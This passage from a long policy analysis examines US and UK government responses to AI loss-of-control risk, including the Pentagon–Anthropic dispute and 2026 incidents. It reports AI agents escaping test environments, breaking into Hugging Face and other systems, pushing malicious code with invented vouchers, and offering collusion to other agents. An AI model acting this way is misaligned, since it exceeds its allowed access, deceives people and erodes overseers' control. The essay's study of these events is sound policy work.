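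The NSA's interest in Mythos also fits its mission, since a model that finds weaknesses in networks is both a threat its staff must study and a tool they would want. In June an executive order on AI and cybersecurity established voluntary testing of new models under the NSA, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This gives the agency a recognized role in dealing with one kind of misuse. But neither its testing nor its use of Mythos made anyone responsible for deciding whether Claude was fit to control a weapon.

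### Access or control

An agency that depends on a supplier might play down the product's faults to keep using it, and come to see the supplier's limits on its use as the real danger. Michael's memorandum is close to an example, since it listed Anthropic's insistence on its terms as a reason for raising the company's risk level. The department had worked under stricter terms for about two years without identifying any supply chain risk.

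But a department that cared only about access would probably have kept Claude. If it wanted the most useful software, it would accept Anthropic's two bans as long as the uses they ruled out were worth less than Claude's advantage over the next-best model plus the burden of switching. Switching would have been hard in February, because Claude was already built into other companies' military software and the department had no other model ready to replace it in classified work. Lin describes no operation that the bans had prevented. Unless officials expected the bans to get in their way much more later, the department had more to lose by replacing Claude than by accepting them.

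The Pentagon's desire for control explains its refusal better. Hegseth objected to a company having a "veto", and Michael objected to calling a company for permission. The Pentagon also had a reasonable concern about precedent. If each supplier could add its own conditions, commanders would have to know the conditions on each model, and these might change with every new contract. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made a similar case. He granted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he thought the court had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor the military relies on reserves control over lawful uses.

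Even this explanation is incomplete, because OpenAI says the Pentagon accepted similar limits from it. In July the company said its contracts barred the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or for directing autonomous weapons. It added that companies should inform such decisions, "not make them alone". The full contracts are not public, so the limits may be weaker than they sound. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked note to his staff, but he was a competitor who had just lost the business. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon was willing to accept the bans, and in Anthropic's case it objected to who would interpret them or to how publicly the company had defended them.

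By September the department had made itself less dependent on any one supplier. Michael said that about 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, and that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of what happened with the company (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that people using Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He had an interest in saying so, and Vincent's report included no test results. But using several models reduces *s* in any future dispute, and a company whose product is easy to replace will find it harder to insist on a safety condition. In an October court filing described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former senior officials from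 Republican and Democratic administrations warned that the designation would also discourage developers from adopting safeguards.

### When the government owns the weapon

Nuclear weapons are the clearest contrast. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government control of nuclear materials and put weapons research under a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. Universities and companies ran laboratories and factories for the commission, but none could sell the Air Force a bomb with conditions on its use.

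Government ownership of nuclear weapons did not prevent disputes over safety. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the American ones in Europe to prevent unauthorized use. Some officers worried that a lock might make a weapon useless when they needed it. The Pentagon's lawyers later made much the same complaint about Claude's trained refusals. But Kennedy could order the locks, and elected leaders and their subordinates decided who got the codes, whereas a private company designed Claude's refusals and wrote the rules.

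Government ownership did not protect people who objected, either. In 1949 a committee of scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead. When the Atomic Energy Commission later moved to revoke Oppenheimer's security clearance, its charges included his opposition to the bomb, though its final decision in 1954 rested on his character and associations. Unlike Oppenheimer, Amodei could refuse to sell the government the technology in dispute. His ability to withhold Claude gave his objection more force and made it look to Hegseth like an attempt to seize power over military operations.

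So owning a tool does not by itself make an agency speak up about its dangers. In Niskanen's model, alarm about an enemy helps an agency's budget, but alarm about its own tool would hurt it, whether the tool is a bomb the government owns or software it rents. Civilian ownership mainly changes who knows about the tool's faults and who can refuse to supply it.

### A warning from a supplier

Amodei's warning about autonomous weapons had no natural advocate inside the Pentagon. The CDAO had signed the contract, but its main job was to expand the use of AI, and its Responsible AI Division was understaffed. Michael supervised the office, led the talks and wrote the case against Anthropic, so no one in a comparable position was separately responsible for judging whether Amodei was right about Claude's reliability.

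The department could easily replace Anthropic, since other companies sold similar models. But its lawyers had conceded that all such models are black boxes, so switching suppliers does not remove the unreliability that worried Amodei. At the oral argument in May, Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both judges treated this as a reason to defer to the Pentagon about one vendor, but it is at least as good a reason for caution about the models that replaced Claude.

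Anthropic knew the most about how Claude fails, although the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each version before using it. But the company's warnings reached officials during a contract negotiation, when buyers normally discount what a seller tells them. Hegseth dismissed them as "corporate virtue-signaling". Anthropic does gain from a reputation for safety, but it expected the full set of measures to cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, which suggests that its warnings were sincere. Thayer's institute cited the company's statements about the dangers of advanced AI in urging the court to side with the Pentagon, as Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

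Officials fit the dispute with Anthropic into an existing mission by describing it as a supply chain risk. Congress wrote the older of the two laws because it feared attacks on military networks through the global technology industry, and in its 2012 instructions the Pentagon referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Michael accordingly wrote about a "hostile party" that might tamper with Claude. The Pentagon had once asked JASON about verifying AI systems in general, but in court it presented the same problem as a question about one company's loyalty.

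It is unclear how much of this officials believed. Removing Claude from classified systems was expensive and disruptive, which might suggest that they believed it, but they were following orders from the president and the secretary. Michael's friendly email of March 4 and the talks about Mythos are hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The warning that Anthropic might disable Claude in wartime was threat inflation by the usual definition, because the government produced no evidence that the company could do it. The more modest claim, that refusals a supplier had trained into its model could surprise a commander, was reasonable.

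The Pentagon was using this alarm to try to make a supplier accept its terms while other suppliers watched, whereas the Air Force in 1960 had used alarm to ask for a larger budget. Political leaders also took the lead. The department had found no such risk before March 2, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment.

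## How defense officials responded to the AI incidents and slowdown calls of 2026

In September 2026, six months after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the entire AI industry to slow down. Two senior defense officials publicly rejected the idea and told the country to keep going. This time the alarm came from companies that build AI, whereas Air Force generals had raised it during the missile gap.

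### Agents that left their tests

The executives' warnings followed a series of accidents. In July, some AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models and data. The Hungarian newspaper Népszava reported that the agents broke their own rules because they could not complete their task any other way. According to METR, a research group that tests AI models, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI traced the break-in to its agents only after Hugging Face disclosed it.

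At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organizations during tests it had set up wrongly. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed U.S. government sites, and that the company had paused training its latest models.

These accidents were loss of control on a small scale. OpenAI did not know for days that its own agents were responsible. But people had set the agents' tasks, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had traced the attack, so a skeptic could reasonably call the episode a security failure in a test laboratory. The incidents are weak evidence that an AI system might escape permanently, but much stronger evidence that companies could not always keep their agents inside a test.

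### Amodei's essay and the Pentagon's replies

On September 12 Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". MeriTalk quotes its central demand: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators regardless of what its competitors did.

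Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a slowdown, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. A former Anthropic researcher estimated a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years. On September 23 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause the development of advanced AI until safeguards were in place.

In a Politico report relayed by Népszava, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that winning the AI race was probably one of the country's most important tasks, both militarily and economically, and that the United States must not lose.

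Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, answered the executives more directly. On September 23, hours before China's president, Xi Jinping, was due to arrive in the United States, he told a Punchbowl News audience that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". He granted that any technology carries risks, but said the American technology sector was ahead and would stay ahead. He reported that up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, compared with perhaps 80,000 AI users in the whole department before the platform launched. Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reported the disarmament remark below a headline about the platform's popularity.

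Stanley described an American lead and warned against giving it up, so he was not inflating the Chinese threat in the usual way. His disarmament metaphor is still misleading, because disarming means giving up weapons and the Pentagon would keep every model it was using under Amodei's proposal. Amodei had also called for cooperation between countries, so "unilateral" fits only the part of his plan that American companies could start on their own, which Chinese companies had not promised to match.

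Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, criticized the Pentagon's position. According to Népszava, he argued that a runaway AI that breaks into websites and damages systems is as dangerous to the Pentagon as to any other organization. He thought the department could be very good at assessing such risks but had so far avoided that responsibility.

Other Democrats were worried about the AI that the armed forces already used. According to Briseño's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (2026), they wrote to defense officials that the department had put adoption ahead of governance, and that this may have led to faulty AI-assisted operations. Blumenthal, by contrast, was describing something closer to loss of control. Neither concern had much effect on an administration whose president thought that advanced AI would remain under human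 control.

### What the White House did

Executive Order 14409 was the June order that gave the NSA a role in testing new models. In its section on frontier models (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, 60 days to work on the models' secure deployment. He also told officials to hire more cybersecurity specialists and direct available funds toward AI that finds software flaws, so the work concerned what a model could do to computer networks.

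The 60 days ran out in early August. At about that time, the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, according to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026). Lawmakers called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc", while technology companies offered ideas that would protect their federal contracts. The secrecy makes the Pentagon's part hard to judge, and defense officials may have pressed the companies harder in private than their public remarks suggest.

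On September 29 Trump invited nearly two dozen technology leaders to lunch at the White House. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarized the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary.

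The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems. As part of the monitoring, they would ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. This promise came closer to addressing the summer's accidents than anything else in the government's September documents. However, the government did not take on any inspections itself. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories named no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Vice President JD Vance presented the approach as working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

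Hours after the lunch, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the full text. The order assigns no work on safety. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term, and made the order subject to the money Congress had already provided.

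Until Congress acts, "super intelligence" has the same legal definition as "artificial intelligence." Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarizes that definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people have set, which would include a spam filter. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, so an official who wants to warn about such a system now has to explain that he is using the narrower meaning. In Eden's terms, Trump changed the categories through which agencies describe AI, and the new category does not distinguish the systems that worry Amodei from other AI. Some experts told Terrill, for *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026), that the term was more aspirational than accurate.

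Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds that the order creates no duties for companies and no penalties. Trump used harsher language on October 8, when he posted that the White House considers anyone who still says "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY".

### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Clayton had been confirmed only in July, and had previously run the Securities and Exchange Commission and been the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the Pentagon's case against Anthropic; Andrew Ferguson of the Federal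 Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management.

Politico obtained the Force's charter. According to the newsletter The White Rabbit Report's *The Task Force Is Real. The Quantum Election Sweep Isn't in the Memo* (2026), the charter gives members 120 days to report on risks, civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for models and overregulation, and lets them extend the deadline. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. If the 120 days began on October 4, when Trump named Clayton, the report is due on February 1, 2027. The Pentagon's committee on AGI must report to Congress one day earlier.

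Trump said the Force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The assignment is unusually broad for an intelligence chief. DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) describes it as running domestic debates on technology and economic policy.

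Clayton's appointment does not clearly make any defense agency responsible for the danger, because he chairs the Force as the president's choice and the intelligence agencies gained no mission or staff to go with the role. He is also in charge of both judging foreign AI threats and recommending how lightly to regulate American AI companies. He might use his access to intelligence to warn about the dangers of both foreign and American AI, but he could just as easily let his regulatory role soften what he says about foreign threats.

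On November 5 the Justice Department announced its own task force to work with Clayton's. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists the task force's duties, which include coordinating prosecutions, setting enforcement priorities and advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The task force targets foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters who misuse AI, so its targets would not include a company that lost control of its own system without breaking the law.

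On November 13, the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. The office got a new logo and web address, but its programs, open solicitations and partnerships continued unchanged, according to ExecutiveGov. Stanley said its mission was to use "sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain". He announced no new hiring for the office's understaffed Responsible AI Division.

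| Measure | New money | New staff | Task closest to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, June | Redirects available funds | More hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Work on secure deployment of frontier models, partly through the NSA |
| White House accord, September 29 | None | None in government | Companies promise that models will not enter systems in unintended ways |
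| Executive Order 14434, September 29 | None | None | None |
| Super Intelligence Force, October | None announced | Officials with other jobs | A report on risks and standards for models |
| Justice Department task force, November | None announced | Existing officials | Prosecuting misuse |
| Renaming of the CDAO, November 13 | None announced | None announced | None |

None of these measures gave a defense agency money or permanent staff to deal with loss of control. The companies voluntarily took on the most substantial new duty. Clayton's report could still change this, because its subject, "risks," is broad enough to include AI that escapes its developers. But the report could instead focus on cybercrime and overregulation.

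Nobody had proposed spending on protection against runaway AI at the scale the Pentagon was seeking for drones. At a Senate hearing in May, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said the Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that she asked Michael whether the rules on autonomous weapons were keeping up. He answered that they "absolutely" needed updating, partly because of what an enemy could do and partly because of lessons from the war with Iran.

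### Whether the companies inflate the threat

Critics have applied the theory of threat inflation to the AI companies. A company that calls its product dangerous also advertises how powerful it is, and safety rules that a large company can easily afford may shut out a smaller rival. In 2023 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, accused large technology companies of spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with free models. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to pursue regulatory capture, the use of government rules for a company's own advantage.

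The accord gives this suspicion some support. Its signatories wrote that "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" should adopt the four layers, and that it might eventually make sense to turn them into law. They will also meet regularly to develop standards. Arnold & Porter warns that courts, insurers and government buyers may come to expect even companies that never signed to meet these standards. Six of the largest AI companies could therefore end up writing the rules for the rest. An outside auditor and an independent board committee are minor expenses for Google but a bigger burden for a young company.

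Amodei had answered Sacks in 2025 by pointing out that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had supported exempting smaller developers from California's AI safety law. Some of the best-known warnings also come from people with little to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google, and Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. NDTV reported that the researcher who left Anthropic in September did so before his shares had vested, so speaking out probably cost him money.

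A slowdown could benefit the leading companies by freezing their lead. If that explained their positions, the leaders would favor a slowdown and the companies behind them would object. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did favor one, and Meta objected, but Musk supported Amodei even though his company, xAI, also trailed the leaders. With so few companies, the pattern proves little. Most of the support also committed the companies to little, since an executive can endorse a slowdown in a post and continue as before. OpenAI gave up more by pausing training, though the pause followed an embarrassing accident and the company may have had little choice.

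The companies' claims should be tested in the same way as the Air Force's forecasts, by comparing them with what outsiders can check. The claims about the summer's accidents pass this test well. Hugging Face was a victim with no reason to help OpenAI advertise, and METR's investigators examined what the agents had done. The 10 percent chance of extinction is a personal judgment that nobody can check in this way. Even if it is sincere, it may be inflated, and a listener cannot tell whether it is too high or too low.

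The accord also leaves most of the evidence with the companies, which choose the auditors and agree on the standards among themselves. To correct an AI company's exaggeration or complacency, a defense agency would need its own access to the models, and so far only the NSA has a recognized role of that kind.

Even if every company were inflating the threat, that would not explain the Pentagon's reaction. Raising alarm about loss of control would not get the Pentagon a larger program. It would only slow delivery of the software that Stanley's office is meant to distribute, and might bring new conditions on its use.

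### Why defense officials resisted

The Pentagon's mission of countering foreign adversaries explains much of what the officials said. Meink and Stanley both turned a question about accidents in American laboratories into one about competition with China. Michael had also focused on China in May, when he told Ernst's subcommittee that it was copying American models cheaply and "taking off the guard rails". He said that such copies could become cyber, biological or chemical weapons. So a senior defense official did warn Congress vividly about AI without safeguards when the danger came from an adversary. The July accidents involved no foreign culprit that would have given the Pentagon a role.

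The public would have listened to a warning. According to Hindustan Times, 71 percent of people in a Quinnipiac University poll preferred stricter guardrails on AI, and the White House hoped the new name would improve the technology's image. Agencies seeking funding look for worried audiences like this one. The Pentagon's failure to use it suggests that public demand is not enough to make an agency raise the alarm when it has no program to offer.

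Political direction also mattered, and it probably explains why the replies were so blunt and why no serving official publicly took the other side. Trump had dismissed the concerns, called opposition to AI and data centers a "SICK conspiracy", and argued that China would gain from American restrictions. On the day of Stanley's remarks, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that might hold back innovation. Stanley's remarks matched the president's view, and Meink, a presidential appointee, would very likely have soon lost his job if he had endorsed Amodei's essay.

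Political pressure cannot explain the whole response, because the Pentagon's priorities predated the dispute. Hegseth had put speed ahead of concerns about "imperfect alignment" in January, and the department had said little about AGI under Biden too. The White House then went further than the Pentagon. In late September Trump signed a document about models that break into other systems, and a few days later he created a body with "risks" on its agenda. This gave defense officials some political cover to discuss runaway AI, yet when Stanley renamed his office in November he spoke only of military superiority. The department's continued silence on runaway AI looks more like habit or mission than obedience, though six weeks is a short test and the president was still largely hostile to the subject.

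The most charitable explanation is that officials weighed both dangers and concluded that slowing down was worse. Their case depends on the American lead being narrow, and Michael put it at six to 12 months. If American developers cut their speed by a share *s* for *T* months while Chinese developers carried on as before, the lead would shrink by *sT* months. Working at half speed for a year would shrink it by six months, eliminating the lead under Michael's lower estimate and halving it under his higher one.

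Michael's own testimony weakens this argument. If a share *k* of China's progress comes from copying American models, Chinese developers would also slow down when there was less to copy, and the loss would be only *s*(1 − *k*)*T*. If copying accounts for half of Chinese progress, the loss from the same year at half speed would be three months instead of six. Nobody has a good measure of *k*, and Chinese companies might do more original work if they had less to copy. But an official who describes China as dependent on stolen American progress cannot consistently assume that China would advance just as fast without that progress.

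The Pentagon's slow adoption of AI is another reason to doubt that a slowdown would do so much harm. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that Central Command used Claude through the Maven system to help generate and rank about 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the recent bombing campaign, Operation Epic Fury. But it also reports that the department missed its July deadline for demonstrating the projects in Hegseth's strategy, and argues that the department lacks the trained staff and testing to spread frontier models widely. An organization that cannot yet absorb this year's models would lose little, for a while, if next year's came late. Models that find software flaws are an exception, because a rival could use one almost immediately without retraining its army.

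A considered judgment that slowing down was too dangerous would also have to estimate the danger of not slowing down. Michael cited a government evaluation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology for his claim that the lead over China had recently grown. Neither Stanley nor Meink cited any estimate of how often AI agents leave their test environments or how much harm a worse accident might do. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes test results of this kind. If the Pentagon has a classified equivalent, its officials did not draw on it in public, and Stanley's remark that every technology has risks was not specific to AI. The officials may well have believed that slowing down was dangerous, but it is much less clear that they had formed any belief about the size of the risk they were accepting.

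Later events may put more pressure on defense officials. On October 8 a bipartisan group of senators proposed that the defense secretary set reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). In November Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will investigate the AI companies. Hearings would force defense officials to answer Blumenthal's question under oath, but would change the Pentagon's incentives only if the committees also offered funding in response to their answers.

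## The UK AI Security Institute as an agency that owns the risk

If American defense agencies are quiet about AGI because none of them is responsible for the problem, a government that gave an agency that responsibility should hear more warnings. Britain created such an agency, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. Three years later its directors told the prime minister that AI might advance faster than anyone's ability to control it. No serving American defense official has given as strong a warning in public.

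### From taskforce to institute

In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis at Downing Street. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". That year his government set up a taskforce on the most capable models, soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. In November, at the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak announced that it would become a permanent AI Safety Institute.

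In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute dropped bias and freedom of speech from its agenda and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. It also promised to work more closely with the national security agencies, including the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. Loss of control remained a concern. In a letter placed in the parliamentary libraries, Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. In May 2026 the institute published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

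The institute belongs to a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which budgeted £66 million for it in the 2025–26 financial year and £60 million a year from then until 2030. In its latest annual report, DSIT said the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models. The institute's closest links to the intelligence agencies are through GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in early 2026, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, a branch of GCHQ.

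The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how fragile this makes its access to models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and the institute regained access only after 17 days.

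### What it measured in 2026

In April the institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos was substantially better at offensive cyber work than any model it had tested, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Ministers publicized the danger at once. In *AI cyber threats* (2026), Kendall, the technology secretary, and Jarvis, the security minister, told business leaders that AI models were becoming able to find weaknesses that only a few experts could find before.

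The institute also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. It first found that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to under five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. A planner who relied on the first estimate would have expected task length to grow by a factor of 2.8 in a year, while a doubling time of five months gives a factor of 5.3. The institute calls its set of test tasks "narrow", and success on them does not prove that a model could break into a well-defended bank.

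The institute's most alarming results came from an accident. In late July it compared seven models on a cyber challenge in 122 runs. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it, but the project's human maintainer refused the code. One agent also left messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

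Its staff had made this behavior easier by leaving the internet open, switching off the developers' cyber filters and not telling the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs they had also set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed the task had no legitimate solution. But some agents went beyond their task even when they had the instructions to solve it properly. The institute said it could not tell how likely such behavior was elsewhere, or how far the agent had believed the scenario was fictional.

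### The letter to the prime minister

In November, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), gave a broader warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham, who had taken office in July, read this conclusion to a parliamentary committee on November 30. The directors also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

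They reasoned from the growing use of AI to build AI and, according to a detailed summary of the letter in the business magazine Inc. Russia, used figures from the companies. At Anthropic, Claude did most of the work on 26 percent of research tasks in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing agents that did nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to give the checking to other AI systems, and any mistakes these miss could affect the next generation of models. On this argument, oversight can weaken well before AI builds its successors without human help.

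The directors also gave reasons they might be wrong. Progress could be slowed by shortages of computing power and training data, or by AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. The directors acknowledged that many of their figures came from the developers' own assessments.

### Does the institute exaggerate?

The institute has the usual motives to exaggerate. It exists to study the dangers of advanced AI, so its case for funding weakens if they seem small. Funding has also followed alarm. In October, after the summer's accidents at the institute and the companies, the government promised it an additional £120 million, two years' worth of its planned budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute's evaluation of Mythos had already brought inquiries from other governments, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other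 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), and an agency that is useful to allies is harder to cut.

However, the institute's first estimate of cyber progress was too low, whereas the Air Force's 1960 estimates of Soviet missiles were far too high. The institute's conduct in July also suggests that it had not been exaggerating. It left its agents online without live monitoring, which an organization that had convinced itself that the worst was likely would probably not have done. By its own account, it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

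The institute also publishes good news. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public review of its two years of testing, found that safeguards were improving, although its testers could still get around every system's safeguards. The institute publishes much of its testing software, and it released a 35-page technical report on the July accident. It has not always sought attention in Parliament either. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm a meeting, though the institute may have been busy with the accident.

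The institute could pick up some exaggeration from the companies. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that some commentators wondered whether OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their summer incidents as a stunt to show off their products. The institute's own accident is the best evidence against that suspicion, because the institute had no product to advertise and had to admit its own mistakes. But it has no similar way to check the companies' figures on automated research, and its November warning depends heavily on those figures.

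Politicians can also make a careful estimate sound more certain. Burnham kept the directors' hedge when addressing the committee but added that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He also reported that there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The comparison doesn't include totals, and victims and investigators may have been more likely to look for AI after months of publicity.

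Other critics have pushed the government to do more. PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* argued that Britain must prepare in case developers cannot control their own systems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who consider the institute highly effective, want it to help build a British industry that tests and certifies AI. The government thinks such an industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Building it could strengthen the institute, but would also create companies that profit from fear of untested AI, much like the "cyber-industrial complex" that Brito and Watkins warned about.

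### What the institute can buy and know

The institute shows that a government can spend money to address loss of control. It pays for researchers, computers and tests, which make the agency that buys them larger and more capable, unlike the equipment in the Nunn–Lugar program. But the sums are small, and testing does not stop a runaway system. The institute can detect and describe a danger, but the company decides whether to delay a model.

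Private companies still know the most about their own models, but the institute knows more than an ordinary customer because developers let it test models before release and switch off some of their filters. That access gives it a reason to avoid offending developers, although it did publicly attribute 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions to an Anthropic model.

The institute's mission fits the danger because ministers designed it that way. Its officials also seem to believe what they say. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, De Zoete and Burnikell wrote their letter to brief the prime minister and published it only because he asked them to. They may have expected this, since publication followed within a day or so. But the letter stressed their own uncertainty, and they had little reason to do that if they only wanted to frighten people.

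### The American counterpart

The United States also had an agency that owned the risk to some extent, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, puts the center's funding at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's.

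The American center has too little money to be expected to match the British institute's output, and its staff serve a president who dismisses international guardrails. The American case therefore weakens the simplest version of the "no owner" explanation, because an office responsible for the risk may still say little if it is small and its political superiors would rather hear about other issues.

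### The Ministry of Defence

Britain's armed forces seem no more alarmed than America's. The government's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for much greater use of AI and autonomous systems in the forces, as Hegseth's memorandum did seven months later. The Ministry of Defence has issued no known public warning comparable to the institute's. When Burnham announced his response to the letter, Downing Street gave tasks to the institute, the Cabinet Secretary and the department that had just suffered a cyberattack, but did not mention the Ministry of Defence.

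The ministry may share the institute's worries in private, or it may leave them to the institute, as the Pentagon may have left runaway AI to the Commerce Department under Biden. A defense ministry might even say less about a risk that a civilian agency owns.

GCHQ's cyber branch has been more outspoken, warning that Britain should be ready for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. But a hostile attacker is a familiar danger, and American cyber agencies warn about it too. The heads of the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have jointly urged organizations to strengthen their defenses. Britain and the United States differ most clearly over loss of control, and most British statements about it have come from the institute and the prime minister.

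### Whether concern created the institute

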